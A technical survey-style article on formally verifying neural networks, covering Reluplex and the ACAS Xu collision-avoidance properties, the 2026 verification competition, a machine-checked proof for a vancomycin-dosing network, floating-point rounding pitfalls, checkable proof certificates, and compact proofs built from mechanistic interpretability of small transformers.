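One detail is missing, because the inputs of a network can also be fractions. Take the four rules "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". They contradict each other, but with a and b both at one half, each of the four expressions equals 1. The network therefore needs an extra output for each input x:

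ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x)

This is the distance between x and one half. If we require it to equal one half, x has to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues use a similar construction, but the range they give for its output also allows x = 0.5. Requiring the output to equal the largest value in that range fixes the proof.

Any formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can be turned into a network in this way, and the network is not much larger than the formula. A verifier that was fast for every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be made true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. Verification is also no harder than other NP-complete problems, since one can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

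NP-completeness doesn't mean that a particular proof will be slow. The checks on the A-7 tables had a similar worst case and took four minutes. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that uses this construction to turn 100 random formulas into networks, so that the organisers know the right answers in advance. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and half of them are satisfiable.

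The theoretical limits are more severe for other kinds of network. A recurrent network reads a sequence and feeds some of its values back into itself at each step, so it can run for as long as the sequence lasts. Bollig covers the question of whether such a network accepts any sequence at all. This question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm, however slow, can answer it correctly for every recurrent network. The reason is roughly that a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can predict what every program will do. An engineer who limits the length of the sequence can write out the steps as an ordinary network without feedback, which makes an exact answer possible again for ReLU units.

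A transformer that reads an input of fixed length also performs a fixed number of steps, but it uses the exponential function and often uses smooth functions instead of ReLUs. Verification methods that rely on straight lines can only approximate these functions. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, verification with smooth functions is at least as hard as with ReLUs, and researchers have not yet established exactly how hard it is.

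### Ten days of computing in 2017

General-purpose solvers performed poorly on the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit per problem. Two solved none, two solved two each, and the best solved three. These solvers treat every ReLU as an either-or choice, which soon produces too many combinations to try.

Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Its name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with values that violate some of the inequalities and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex does the same with ReLUs. It stores each unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them be temporarily inconsistent, and corrects them as it goes. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times.

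These are the results for the ten properties, with the times converted to hours:

| | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | the same: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 | intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 |
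| 4 | intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6 | intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | the same, after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
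| 9 | intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 6 |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and left 5 undecided. The times in the table add up to about ten days. Reluplex was a large advance, since earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

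Property 2 was refuted because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may therefore keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real error, because the network's output at that input did not match the lookup table it was meant to approximate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

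Katz and colleagues also tested *local robustness* at five inputs to one network. A network is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated small distance. For the first input, Reluplex found a different advisory within a distance of 0.05 but proved that there was none within 0.025. Each proof covers only the inputs near one point. Checking global robustness means comparing every pair of nearby inputs, which requires two copies of the network in the same formula, and this check worked only for small networks.

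Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers, as most programs do, and checked from time to time that the accumulated error was still small. Katz and colleagues left stronger guarantees of soundness to future work, so the results marked "proved" in the table are slightly less certain than a strict proof would make them.

### The same properties in 2026

The 2026 competition checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, so the whole set could take at most six hours. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors (GPUs), which can compute bounds for thousands of subproblems at once.

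Vibecheck, which also came second overall, is unusual because its developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered in the competition, show how much these proofs depend on splitting. The tool searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties; the other 85 needed more than this single pass. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found 33 counterexamples but proved no properties.

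CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The benchmark tests whether each of two image networks keeps its answer when the pixels of a photograph change slightly. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 160 of the 200 problems within 100 seconds each. It proved that the answer stays the same in 127 of them and refuted this in the other 33.

On another set of image problems, the same tool solved 38 out of 60 (63%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, deliberately chose hard problems. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It failed to finish 2,994 of them (about 5%). He then took ten problems per network, including three from those failures.

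Neither percentage is therefore a general success rate for image networks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out the photographs for which plain CROWN is enough. On the other hand, Kaulen's six networks were trained to make proofs easier, so an ordinary network of the same size could well be harder to verify.

### How large a network can be

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases), but proofs now extend to networks with millions. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks, which has 3.8 million parameters. The properties in that benchmark are local, so each proof covers only small changes to one photograph.

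Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark of larger networks, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, that generate pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. Each property requires the vehicle to appear at roughly the right distance for a small range of inputs, and the best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties. But these totals cover eight networks, so they don't show that any of the proofs concerned the largest. The networks also have only five inputs, which makes the set of cases easier to divide than it would be for a photograph with thousands of pixel values.

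The largest network on the competition's list is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its inclusion shows that people are trying to verify networks of this size, but not that they have succeeded. Some of the 18 properties allow a change to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

To test memory use, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with over a billion weights. The calculation needed about 27 gigabytes on one GPU, and splitting it between two halved the amount on each. They did not report a proved property for this network.

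In their other tests, the method that divides the work between GPUs had to use plain intervals for some units. In a six-layer network, this moved the bounds by up to 792 from those computed on a single GPU. The wider bounds were still correct, but they would rarely prove anything. A second method stores the weights in pieces and reassembles them for each layer. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, but reduces peak memory less.

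Work on language models is at an earlier stage. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step "towards" a way of representing sets of values in large GPT models. The competition benchmark closest to this subject is safeNLP. A language model converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorts them into two classes. For example, the network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a human. The verifier takes a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence and tries to prove that every point in it gets the same classification. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model, which could place another rewording of the same question outside the box.

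The competition's benchmark for image transformers is also small. Its two networks have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the people who proposed it simplified the design to make verification feasible.

### What the ten properties leave out

The inputs in property 3 describe a very late stage of an encounter. The aircraft are flying almost directly towards each other, and their speeds add up to at least 1,940 feet per second. They are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they will meet in under a second. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second, so it can hardly help by then. Advising "clear of conflict" would be wrong, but a useful system has to give the right advice much earlier, and property 3 does not apply at 1,900 feet or at 10,000.

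The property also covers only one side of the head-on case. A relative heading of 3.12 radians satisfies the condition ψ ≥ 3.10, but the equally dangerous mirror-image heading of −3.12 does not.

Property 7 applies to every combination of inputs for one network. If we take its ranges as the full input space, property 1 covers about one part in 5,000, and property 3 about one part in 40 million. Volume is a crude measure, since a head-on encounter matters far more than its share of the space suggests, but the proofs still do not cover most inputs. Reluplex could not decide property 7. The three best tools have since decided it, but the property only rules out strong turns.

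Tools can prove properties over a whole input space for smaller networks. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition contains networks that certify the safety of simple control systems. These networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and their properties must hold in every state within the system's limits. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving half and refuting half.

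The ten properties also treat each network separately, so they cannot rule out conflicts between one network's advice and the next one's. The competition's standard format could not express requirements involving several networks until a new version was released in 2026. The organisers also added two ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in that version. A proof that pilots who follow the advice will avoid a collision would also have to include the movement of both aircraft. For this purpose, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier proofs about the lookup table.

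Requiring a network to agree with the table would be much more demanding, because the table gives a score for every advisory in every situation it covers. A network can satisfy all ten properties and still differ from the table wherever none of them applies. For 43 of the 45 networks, none applies when the intruder is between 400 and 1,500 feet away.

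## A drug-delivery controller: joining a network proof to a system proof

The ACAS Xu properties concern a network's output at a single moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on how they move afterwards. A proof about the outcome has to cover the *closed loop*, meaning the network, the physical system it controls, and the feedback between them. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a network that doses an antibiotic. It proves that, in a model of the body, the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe limit, no matter how many doses the patient receives.

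The drug is vancomycin, which hospitals use against severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little leaves the infection untreated. Every 12 hours, the network receives five numbers (the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and returns the next dose. It has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 ReLU units, which makes it slightly smaller than an ACAS Xu network. Sirman and colleagues trained it on data from 50 simulated patients whose doses came from a rule-based program.

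### From one dose to any number of doses

The model treats the body as a single container that absorbs and eliminates the drug at fixed rates. If a patient takes a dose *D*, the concentration after *t* hours is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here *V* is the volume in which the drug spreads, kₐ the rate of absorption and kₑ the rate of elimination. The concentration first rises and then falls. It peaks at

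t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

For an invented patient with kₐ = 0.2 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the concentration peaks 6.9 hours after the dose. At that time the two exponentials are ½ and ¼, which differ by ¼, so the peak is D · 0.04 · ¼, or D/100. A dose of 1,000 mg therefore raises the concentration by at most 10 mg per litre.

Say the safe limit for this patient is 40 mg per litre, and write f(c) for the dose the network gives at concentration *c*. The network then has to satisfy

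c + f(c)/100 ≤ 40, for every c from 0 to 40

At a concentration of 30, it may give at most 1,000 mg, and at 40 it may give nothing. This property does not mention time, but it is enough to keep the patient below the limit indefinitely. The proof is an induction over the doses:

1. The patient starts at a concentration *c* within the limit. The first dose adds at most its peak, and the property keeps the sum within the limit.
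2. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until a later dose is due. The earlier doses have all passed their peaks, because 12 hours is longer than 6.9, so what remains of them can only decline. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and the property again keeps the sum within the limit.

The published theorem is slightly weaker than this argument, because its total counts only the doses from the controller and omits any drug already in the blood at the start. A patient who starts at 39 mg per litre still has almost 12 mg per litre of that drug when the second dose is due, but the theorem calculates the second dose as if none remained. Adding the starting amount to the total, as a term that only declines, would fix this, and the network property is already strong enough for the longer proof.

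### One specification for three tools

Turning this argument into a machine-checked proof takes three tools. A machine-learning framework produces the network, a solver checks its weights, and a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person, checks the induction. Each tool has its own input format, so by default engineers write the property three times and judge informally whether the versions agree. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues avoid this with *Vehicle*, a language in which engineers write the specification once and a compiler translates it for all three tools.

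The translation matters because networks usually work on rescaled inputs. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a car that must stay on a road in a cross-wind. Its position can range from −4 to 4 metres, and the network receives it as a number from 0 to 1. The specification requires the position to stay between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, but in the solver's version these limits become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If the rescaling were wrong, the solver might correctly prove a property of the wrong positions. An expert on cars could check the version in metres but would be unlikely to notice an error in the rescaled one. Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect the two versions.

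The Vancomycert specification names the five inputs, defines the rescaling, gives a permitted range for each input and states the condition on the dose. The rates, volume and limit are parameters that the user fills in for each patient. The exponentials can be irrational numbers, which Vehicle can't express. Sirman and colleagues therefore replace each exponential with two rational numbers, one slightly too low and one slightly too high, and leave the proof assistant to confirm that the true value lies between them.

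The same specification can also guide training. The compiler turns the property into a penalty, for example

penalty = max(0, c + f(c)/100 − 40)

If the network gives 1,200 mg at a concentration of 30, the penalty is 2. Training adds this penalty to the usual error, which pushes the network towards doses that satisfy the property. This is useful because networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes training for a property and verifying it as parallel pipelines, only the second of which has a formal language for properties. Sirman and colleagues present Vancomycert as the first study to use the full Vehicle pipeline, but they only mention training for a property, and the training they describe is the ordinary kind.

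Even a penalty of zero on the training examples would not prove the property for other inputs. The compiler therefore produces queries for Marabou, a solver that members of the Reluplex team developed later. Marabou searches for a violation, which here means a concentration of *more than* 40, but it can't handle strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore require the concentration to stay strictly below the limit, so that a violation becomes "40 or more". A patient who is already at the limit would then need a negative dose. To avoid this, they apply the strict condition only up to 99% of the limit. In the last 1%, the dose must be smaller than a tiny number, and they count such a dose as zero. A real device would have to skip these doses for the proof to apply to it.

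The last step takes place in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Vehicle exports the property that Marabou has checked, and Rocq treats it as an assumption about an unknown function from concentrations to doses. The induction then shows that any function with this property keeps the concentration within the limit.

### Why the two proofs fit together

The network property is a contract that assumes the concentration is within the limit and guarantees a dose that keeps it there. Marabou checks the weights against this contract without modelling time. The proof in Rocq relies on the contract, so it doesn't need the weights. Because the guarantee for one dose establishes the assumption for the next, checking the network once is enough for any number of doses.

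Other verifiers for closed loops simulate the network and the physical system together. At each step, they calculate a set containing every state the system could have reached. The set is always somewhat too large, and the excess grows with each step, so these tools can give guarantees only for a limited time.

The contract also means that a team that retrains the network has to repeat the Marabou check but not the induction. The same is true if a patient has different absorption or elimination rates, in which case the team runs Marabou with the new values. The same network may then fail the check, because it doesn't receive these rates as inputs and would give this patient the same dose as the original one.

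Sirman and colleagues consider VerSAILLE, by Teuber and others, the closest earlier work to theirs. VerSAILLE starts from a contract already proved safe in another proof assistant and derives the network property from it. Teuber and others demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

### When there is no linear property

This approach requires a network property that the solver can handle, which for Marabou means a linear one. Here the property is linear because doubling the dose doubles the peak. The concentration formula contains exponentials, but they depend only on the patient's rates and become constants once those rates are known.

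A small change to the model can make the property nonlinear. In the simulation that produced the training data, the volume *V* depends on the patient's age and weight. But weight is also an input of the network, so using the same volume in the property would mean dividing the dose by a quantity that contains another variable. Sirman and colleagues therefore use a fixed volume to keep the property linear. Dividing the patients into narrow weight groups and assuming the smallest volume in each would also keep it linear, but it would forbid some safe doses. If the network also output the time until the next dose, the exponentials would depend on that output, and the problem would be harder still.

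Sirman and colleagues believe that their method extends to many systems whose response to an action has a single highest peak, but they have not proved this. They acknowledge that no linear network property is sufficient for some systems.

### What the proof does not cover

A network that gave every patient almost no drug would satisfy the contract, because the theorem sets an upper limit on the concentration but no lower one. The theorem therefore rules out an overdose but not a failed treatment. Sirman and colleagues wanted only to show that a network can meet the specification, so they did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

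The property is also limited to temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Many healthy people have a count below 7,500, so the proof about the dose may stop applying once a patient recovers. The proof also relies on a model of the body that assumes the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections by infusion because the gut absorbs very little of it.

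Even within the model, the result depends on the tools. Rocq checks every step of the induction, but not the one fact about the network. Vehicle passes Marabou's verdict on that fact to Rocq as an axiom, without a proof that Rocq could check. Sirman and colleagues warn that a bug in Marabou, or in the export from Vehicle, could invalidate the whole result.

### A true theorem about a program that rounds

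A solver can also be free of bugs and still prove something that is false of the running program, because computers round. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

For real numbers, a larger input never gives a smaller output. But computers usually store a network's values as 32-bit *floating-point* numbers, which have about seven significant digits, and rounding can break this rule. For an input of 15, the program calculates 15/16 = 0.9375 exactly. For an input of 15.00000286, the result should be slightly higher. But the program first adds 1, and just above 16 the available numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so it rounds 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator too large, and the result is 0.93749994,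 which is lower than the result for 15.

The error is tiny, but a network performs thousands or millions of such operations, and the total error also depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. If the dosing network never takes the invented patient's drug level above 35 mg per litre, rounding will not take it above the limit of 40, but a small error is enough to break the property if the level goes right up to the limit. An engineer could prove a stricter limit, such as 39.9, but would then need to know how far rounding can move the output.

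In 2020, Jia and Rinard used numerical errors to refute robustness claims that verifiers had supposedly proved. Szász and others argued in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for the network as a mathematical formula but not for the network that runs. Manino and colleagues conclude from such work that the discrepancies between the two are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

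The verifiers themselves are complex programs, usually with rounding errors of their own. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list how often each tool gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
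| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| five other tools | 0 |

These numbers look worse than they are. Agate is unfinished, and a last-minute bug garbled the counterexamples it found, so many of its 955 failures may have been correct verdicts with unusable evidence. SobolBox relies on samples, and its "proved" results are unsound according to its own description. NeuralSAT and nnenum had 140 of their failures on a single benchmark, the one with reworded sentences. The counts also combine false proofs with missing counterexamples. False proofs are much more dangerous because they could lead someone to use an unsafe network.

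But the competition can miss false proofs. If a tool wrongly reports a property as proved, the organisers will usually notice only if another tool finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, the runner-up, which an AI coding assistant wrote, had no recorded errors. That record is impressive, but it comes from testing, and nobody has proved Vibecheck's code correct.

Rounding makes it difficult even to judge a counterexample. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version. Since 2026, the input has to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property, the counterexample counts against tools that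 claimed a proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the tools that claimed a proof lose none. For example, if a violation requires an output of at least 40, an output of 39.99995 falls into this second group. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference run is itself subject to rounding.

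The SoundnessBench benchmark tests verifiers directly for false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team built it from two networks and 60 problems, some with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. A tool that reports too readily that no counterexample exists will make mistakes. NeuralSAT made eight mistakes. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples but made one mistake. Vibecheck found 39 and made none. CORA found no counterexamples but avoided mistakes by leaving most of the problems undecided.

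### Proofs that a second program can check

Testing can reveal that a verifier is unreliable but can't show that a particular answer is right. For this, the verifier has to provide a proof that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe the form such proofs take. The small network from the ACAS Xu section, with *x* from −1 to 2, can illustrate it:

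y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

To prove that *y* never exceeds 1.2, the verifier looks for an *x* with y ≥ 1.2 and splits the problem at x = 1, as before. If *a* and *b* are the outputs of the two units, the half with x ≥ 1 gives three equations:

y − a + b = 0

a − x = 0

b − x + 1 = 0

Multiplying them by 1, 1 and −1 and adding gives *y* − 1 = 0, which contradicts *y* ≥ 1.2. In the other half, *y* equals ReLU(*x*), which is at most 1 by a lemma, and this again contradicts *y* ≥ 1.2.

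The proof consists of the split, the multipliers and the small lemma about the ReLU. Finding these may take a long search, but checking them does not. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, adds up the equations and compares the result with the bounds. The Farkas lemma shows that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints like these contradict each other.

For real networks, these proofs become extremely large, partly because the verifier stores every lemma it derives, whether or not it is useful. Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

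With such a proof, bugs in the verifier matter much less, and so does who or what wrote it. The proof could also replace the axiom in Vancomycert. SMTCoq already lets Rocq check the results of general-purpose solvers, and Sirman and colleagues suggest that Vehicle could take the same approach. This is not yet routine for networks, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal. A checked proof would still concern the network as a formula over real numbers, so it wouldn't solve the problem with SoftSign.

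### Verifying the code that runs

Verifying the program itself can account for rounding. Manino and colleagues collected 912 verification problems in the programming language C, from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance. For example, a function of one 32-bit number has only about four billion possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

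They then ran eight leading verifiers for ordinary software on the collection. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. The main annual competition for software verifiers has included the collection since its 2026 edition, and Manino and colleagues report moderate progress since they released the collection.

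George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORCHLEAN* that engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format and verify the exported version. If the two programs treat the edges of an image differently, for instance, the proof may not apply to the network in use. TorchLean, which works inside the proof assistant Lean, uses a single definition of the network for running, training and verifying it. The user can interpret the definition with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. Other verifiers can still do the search, but Lean checks the certificates they produce against the definition.

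It is unclear how far this will scale. Daggitt (2026), one of the developers of Vehicle, warns in slides that merely writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the assistant, and that the machine-learning framework PyTorch has more than 3,500 types of operation. According to the Vehicle paper, the largest networks anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred units. TorchLean reduces the work by leaving the search to outside tools, and George and colleagues tested it on selected problems from the network competition. TorchLean can also run networks on GPUs for speed, but the GPU routines are not verified, and George and colleagues explicitly mark them as outside the proofs.

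## A small transformer: proofs built on its internal workings

The proofs about ACAS Xu and the dosing network treat the units inside a network as plain arithmetic, because nobody declared what any of them stands for. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work this out after training by finding the computation that the weights perform. If it succeeds, a proof could use the result to skip most of the cases, as the A-7 checker did with modes.

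Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a very small transformer that receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights, and on average the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all inputs.

### How the network finds the largest number

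The network has one layer and no ReLUs. It gives each of the four numbers an *attention weight*, and the weights add up to 1. Each number then contributes to the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its weight, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then confirmed their findings on the others. The weight a number gets depends almost entirely on its size, and increasing the number by one multiplies the weight by about 3.44. Except for a few of the smallest numbers, each number raises its own score more than it raises any other number's score. The largest number therefore gets the most weight, and its score is usually the highest.

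If the inputs are 45, 45, 45 and 50, the weight on 50 is

3.44⁵ / (3.44⁵ + 3) ≈ 99.4%

With 49, 49, 49 and 50, the 50 gets only 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention. A number raises its own score by about 22 more than it raises the average other score, so the score for 50 exceeds the score for 49 by roughly (0.53 − 0.47) × 22, which is less than 1.5. The last of the four numbers also affects the scores through a direct path that bypasses attention, where the values are typically about 2.5. That hardly matters in the first example but could change the answer in the second. A proof therefore has to account for even the parts of the network that are considered unimportant in the explanation.

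### From 140 trillion operations to two million

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a theorem of the form "the accuracy over all inputs is at least *b*". Unlike the ACAS Xu properties, it permits some wrong answers, but it covers the whole input space. A program calculates *b* from the weights, and a separate mathematical argument shows that the program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the explanation of the network is wrong, the bound is low but still true. Running the program is part of the proof, so the number of arithmetic operations measures the proof's length.

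The simplest program tries all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention only adds up weighted contributions. Take the input 12, 50, 30, 20 and some wrong answer. Let g(t) be the amount by which the number *t* favours the wrong answer over the right one, including its weight and the effect of the direct path. The right answer wins if the four amounts add up to less than zero. If we leave out the small effect of the order, the sum can be split:

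g(12) + g(50) + g(30) + g(20) = ½[2g(12) + g(50) + g(20)] + ½[2g(30) + g(50) + g(20)]

The first bracket belongs to the input 12, 50, 12, 20 and the second to 30, 50, 30, 20. If the network gets both of these right, both brackets are negative, so it also gets the original input right. The program therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). It assumes the worst order for them.

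This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, and the proved accuracy is 95.3%. The missing 4.6 percentage points come from inputs for which the program could not rule out an error.

To go further, the program has to use the way attention depends on the size of the numbers. Numbers far below the largest get so little weight that the program can treat them all alike and assume the worst case. It proves nothing about inputs where another number is close to the largest but not equal to it. It also bounds some parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes *y* and another −*y*, with *y* between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minima are 0 and −10, which give a bound of −10. If the first part is known to depend mainly on *y*, the program can move that part's average for each *y* into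 the second part before taking the minima, which makes the bound exact in this example.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in total. These are the averages for some of them, with costs rounded to the nearest power of two:

| Strategy | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| small numbers treated alike, averages moved | 70.2% | 2 million |
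| the same without moving averages | 34.9% | 2 million |
| cheapest bounds for attention and the direct path | 28.3% | 2 million |

The proofs in the third and fourth rows take about the same amount of computation, but the third proves twice as much because it uses one more fact about the network. Bounds were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

The reduction in computation is much larger for longer lists. For 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof with at most three different numbers took less than two minutes and gave a bound of 88.4%.

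### Small errors that might all point the same way

The attention weights come from a 64 × 64 table, which is the product of several smaller tables of weights. One simple pattern, in which attention rises with size, accounts for nearly all of the large table. Replacing the large table with this pattern causes only a small error, which the program can bound.

Simplifying each of the smaller tables without multiplying them out would take less computation. The error in each is also small, but Gross and colleagues could not show how these errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

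For example, suppose a unit adds up 100 values, each of which is too high or too low by 0.1. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is wrong by about 1. A proof that doesn't track the directions has to allow for an error of 10. If the next layer adds up 100 such totals, the random error grows to about 10 and the worst case to 1,000. The worst case is then about 100 times the random error, and each further layer multiplies that ratio by ten.

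As with bound propagation, splitting the inputs into cases would tighten the bounds, but the aim here is to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors do not accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case, but these would not prove that the network has the stated accuracy.

They also failed to shorten the part of the proof about how each number raises its own score. They knew the network did this, but not how its weights produced this effect, so the program had to multiply out the tables.

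### Proofs that expose a wrong explanation

The transformer for finding the largest number has no ReLUs, which are harder to summarise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers *a* and *b* and returns the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into its ReLU layer and what comes out, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

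∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here *c* is a possible answer, *k* is one of a few frequencies that the network uses, and φ runs from −π to π. The right side is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b*, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each unit supplies one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve. Standard estimates for such approximations then bound the error, so there is no need to try every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues aimed for a relative error below 100%, which is enough to show that the explanation has some validity but falls far short of guaranteeing correct answers.

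*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Wu and colleagues used their explanation to build an idealised version of each network, which is so symmetrical that running it on one input shows how it behaves on all of them. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Where this limit is smaller than the correct answer's lead in the idealised version, the real network must also be right.

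This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It proved nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks did not work as the explanation described.

They also tested an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, and its bound was zero in every case. A more common test is to change some of the network's internal values and see whether the output changes as expected. But Wu and colleagues found that this test seemed to support the earlier explanation even on a network they knew it did not fit. A tight bound is better evidence for an explanation than passing this test. A poor bound is less informative, because the explanation may be partly right and the person who turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

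*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations from other methods. The grade does not depend on whether a person finds the explanation convincing.

### Circuits: which parts matter

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is supposed to produce a certain behaviour. They usually test it by holding the rest of the network at fixed values, such as zero, and comparing the outputs on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced this comparison with a proof. They put the circuit and the full network side by side and had the verifier α,β-CROWN bound the difference between their outputs. They define two guarantees:

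- **Changes to the input:** for all inputs within a small distance of the given ones, the circuit's output stays within a stated tolerance of the network's, while the rest of the network is held at fixed values.
- **Changes to the rest:** for the given inputs themselves, the outputs stay that close when the rest of the network takes any values it could have for inputs in a stated region.

They tested the first guarantee on networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The circuits are made of single units for the digits and image filters for the other three.

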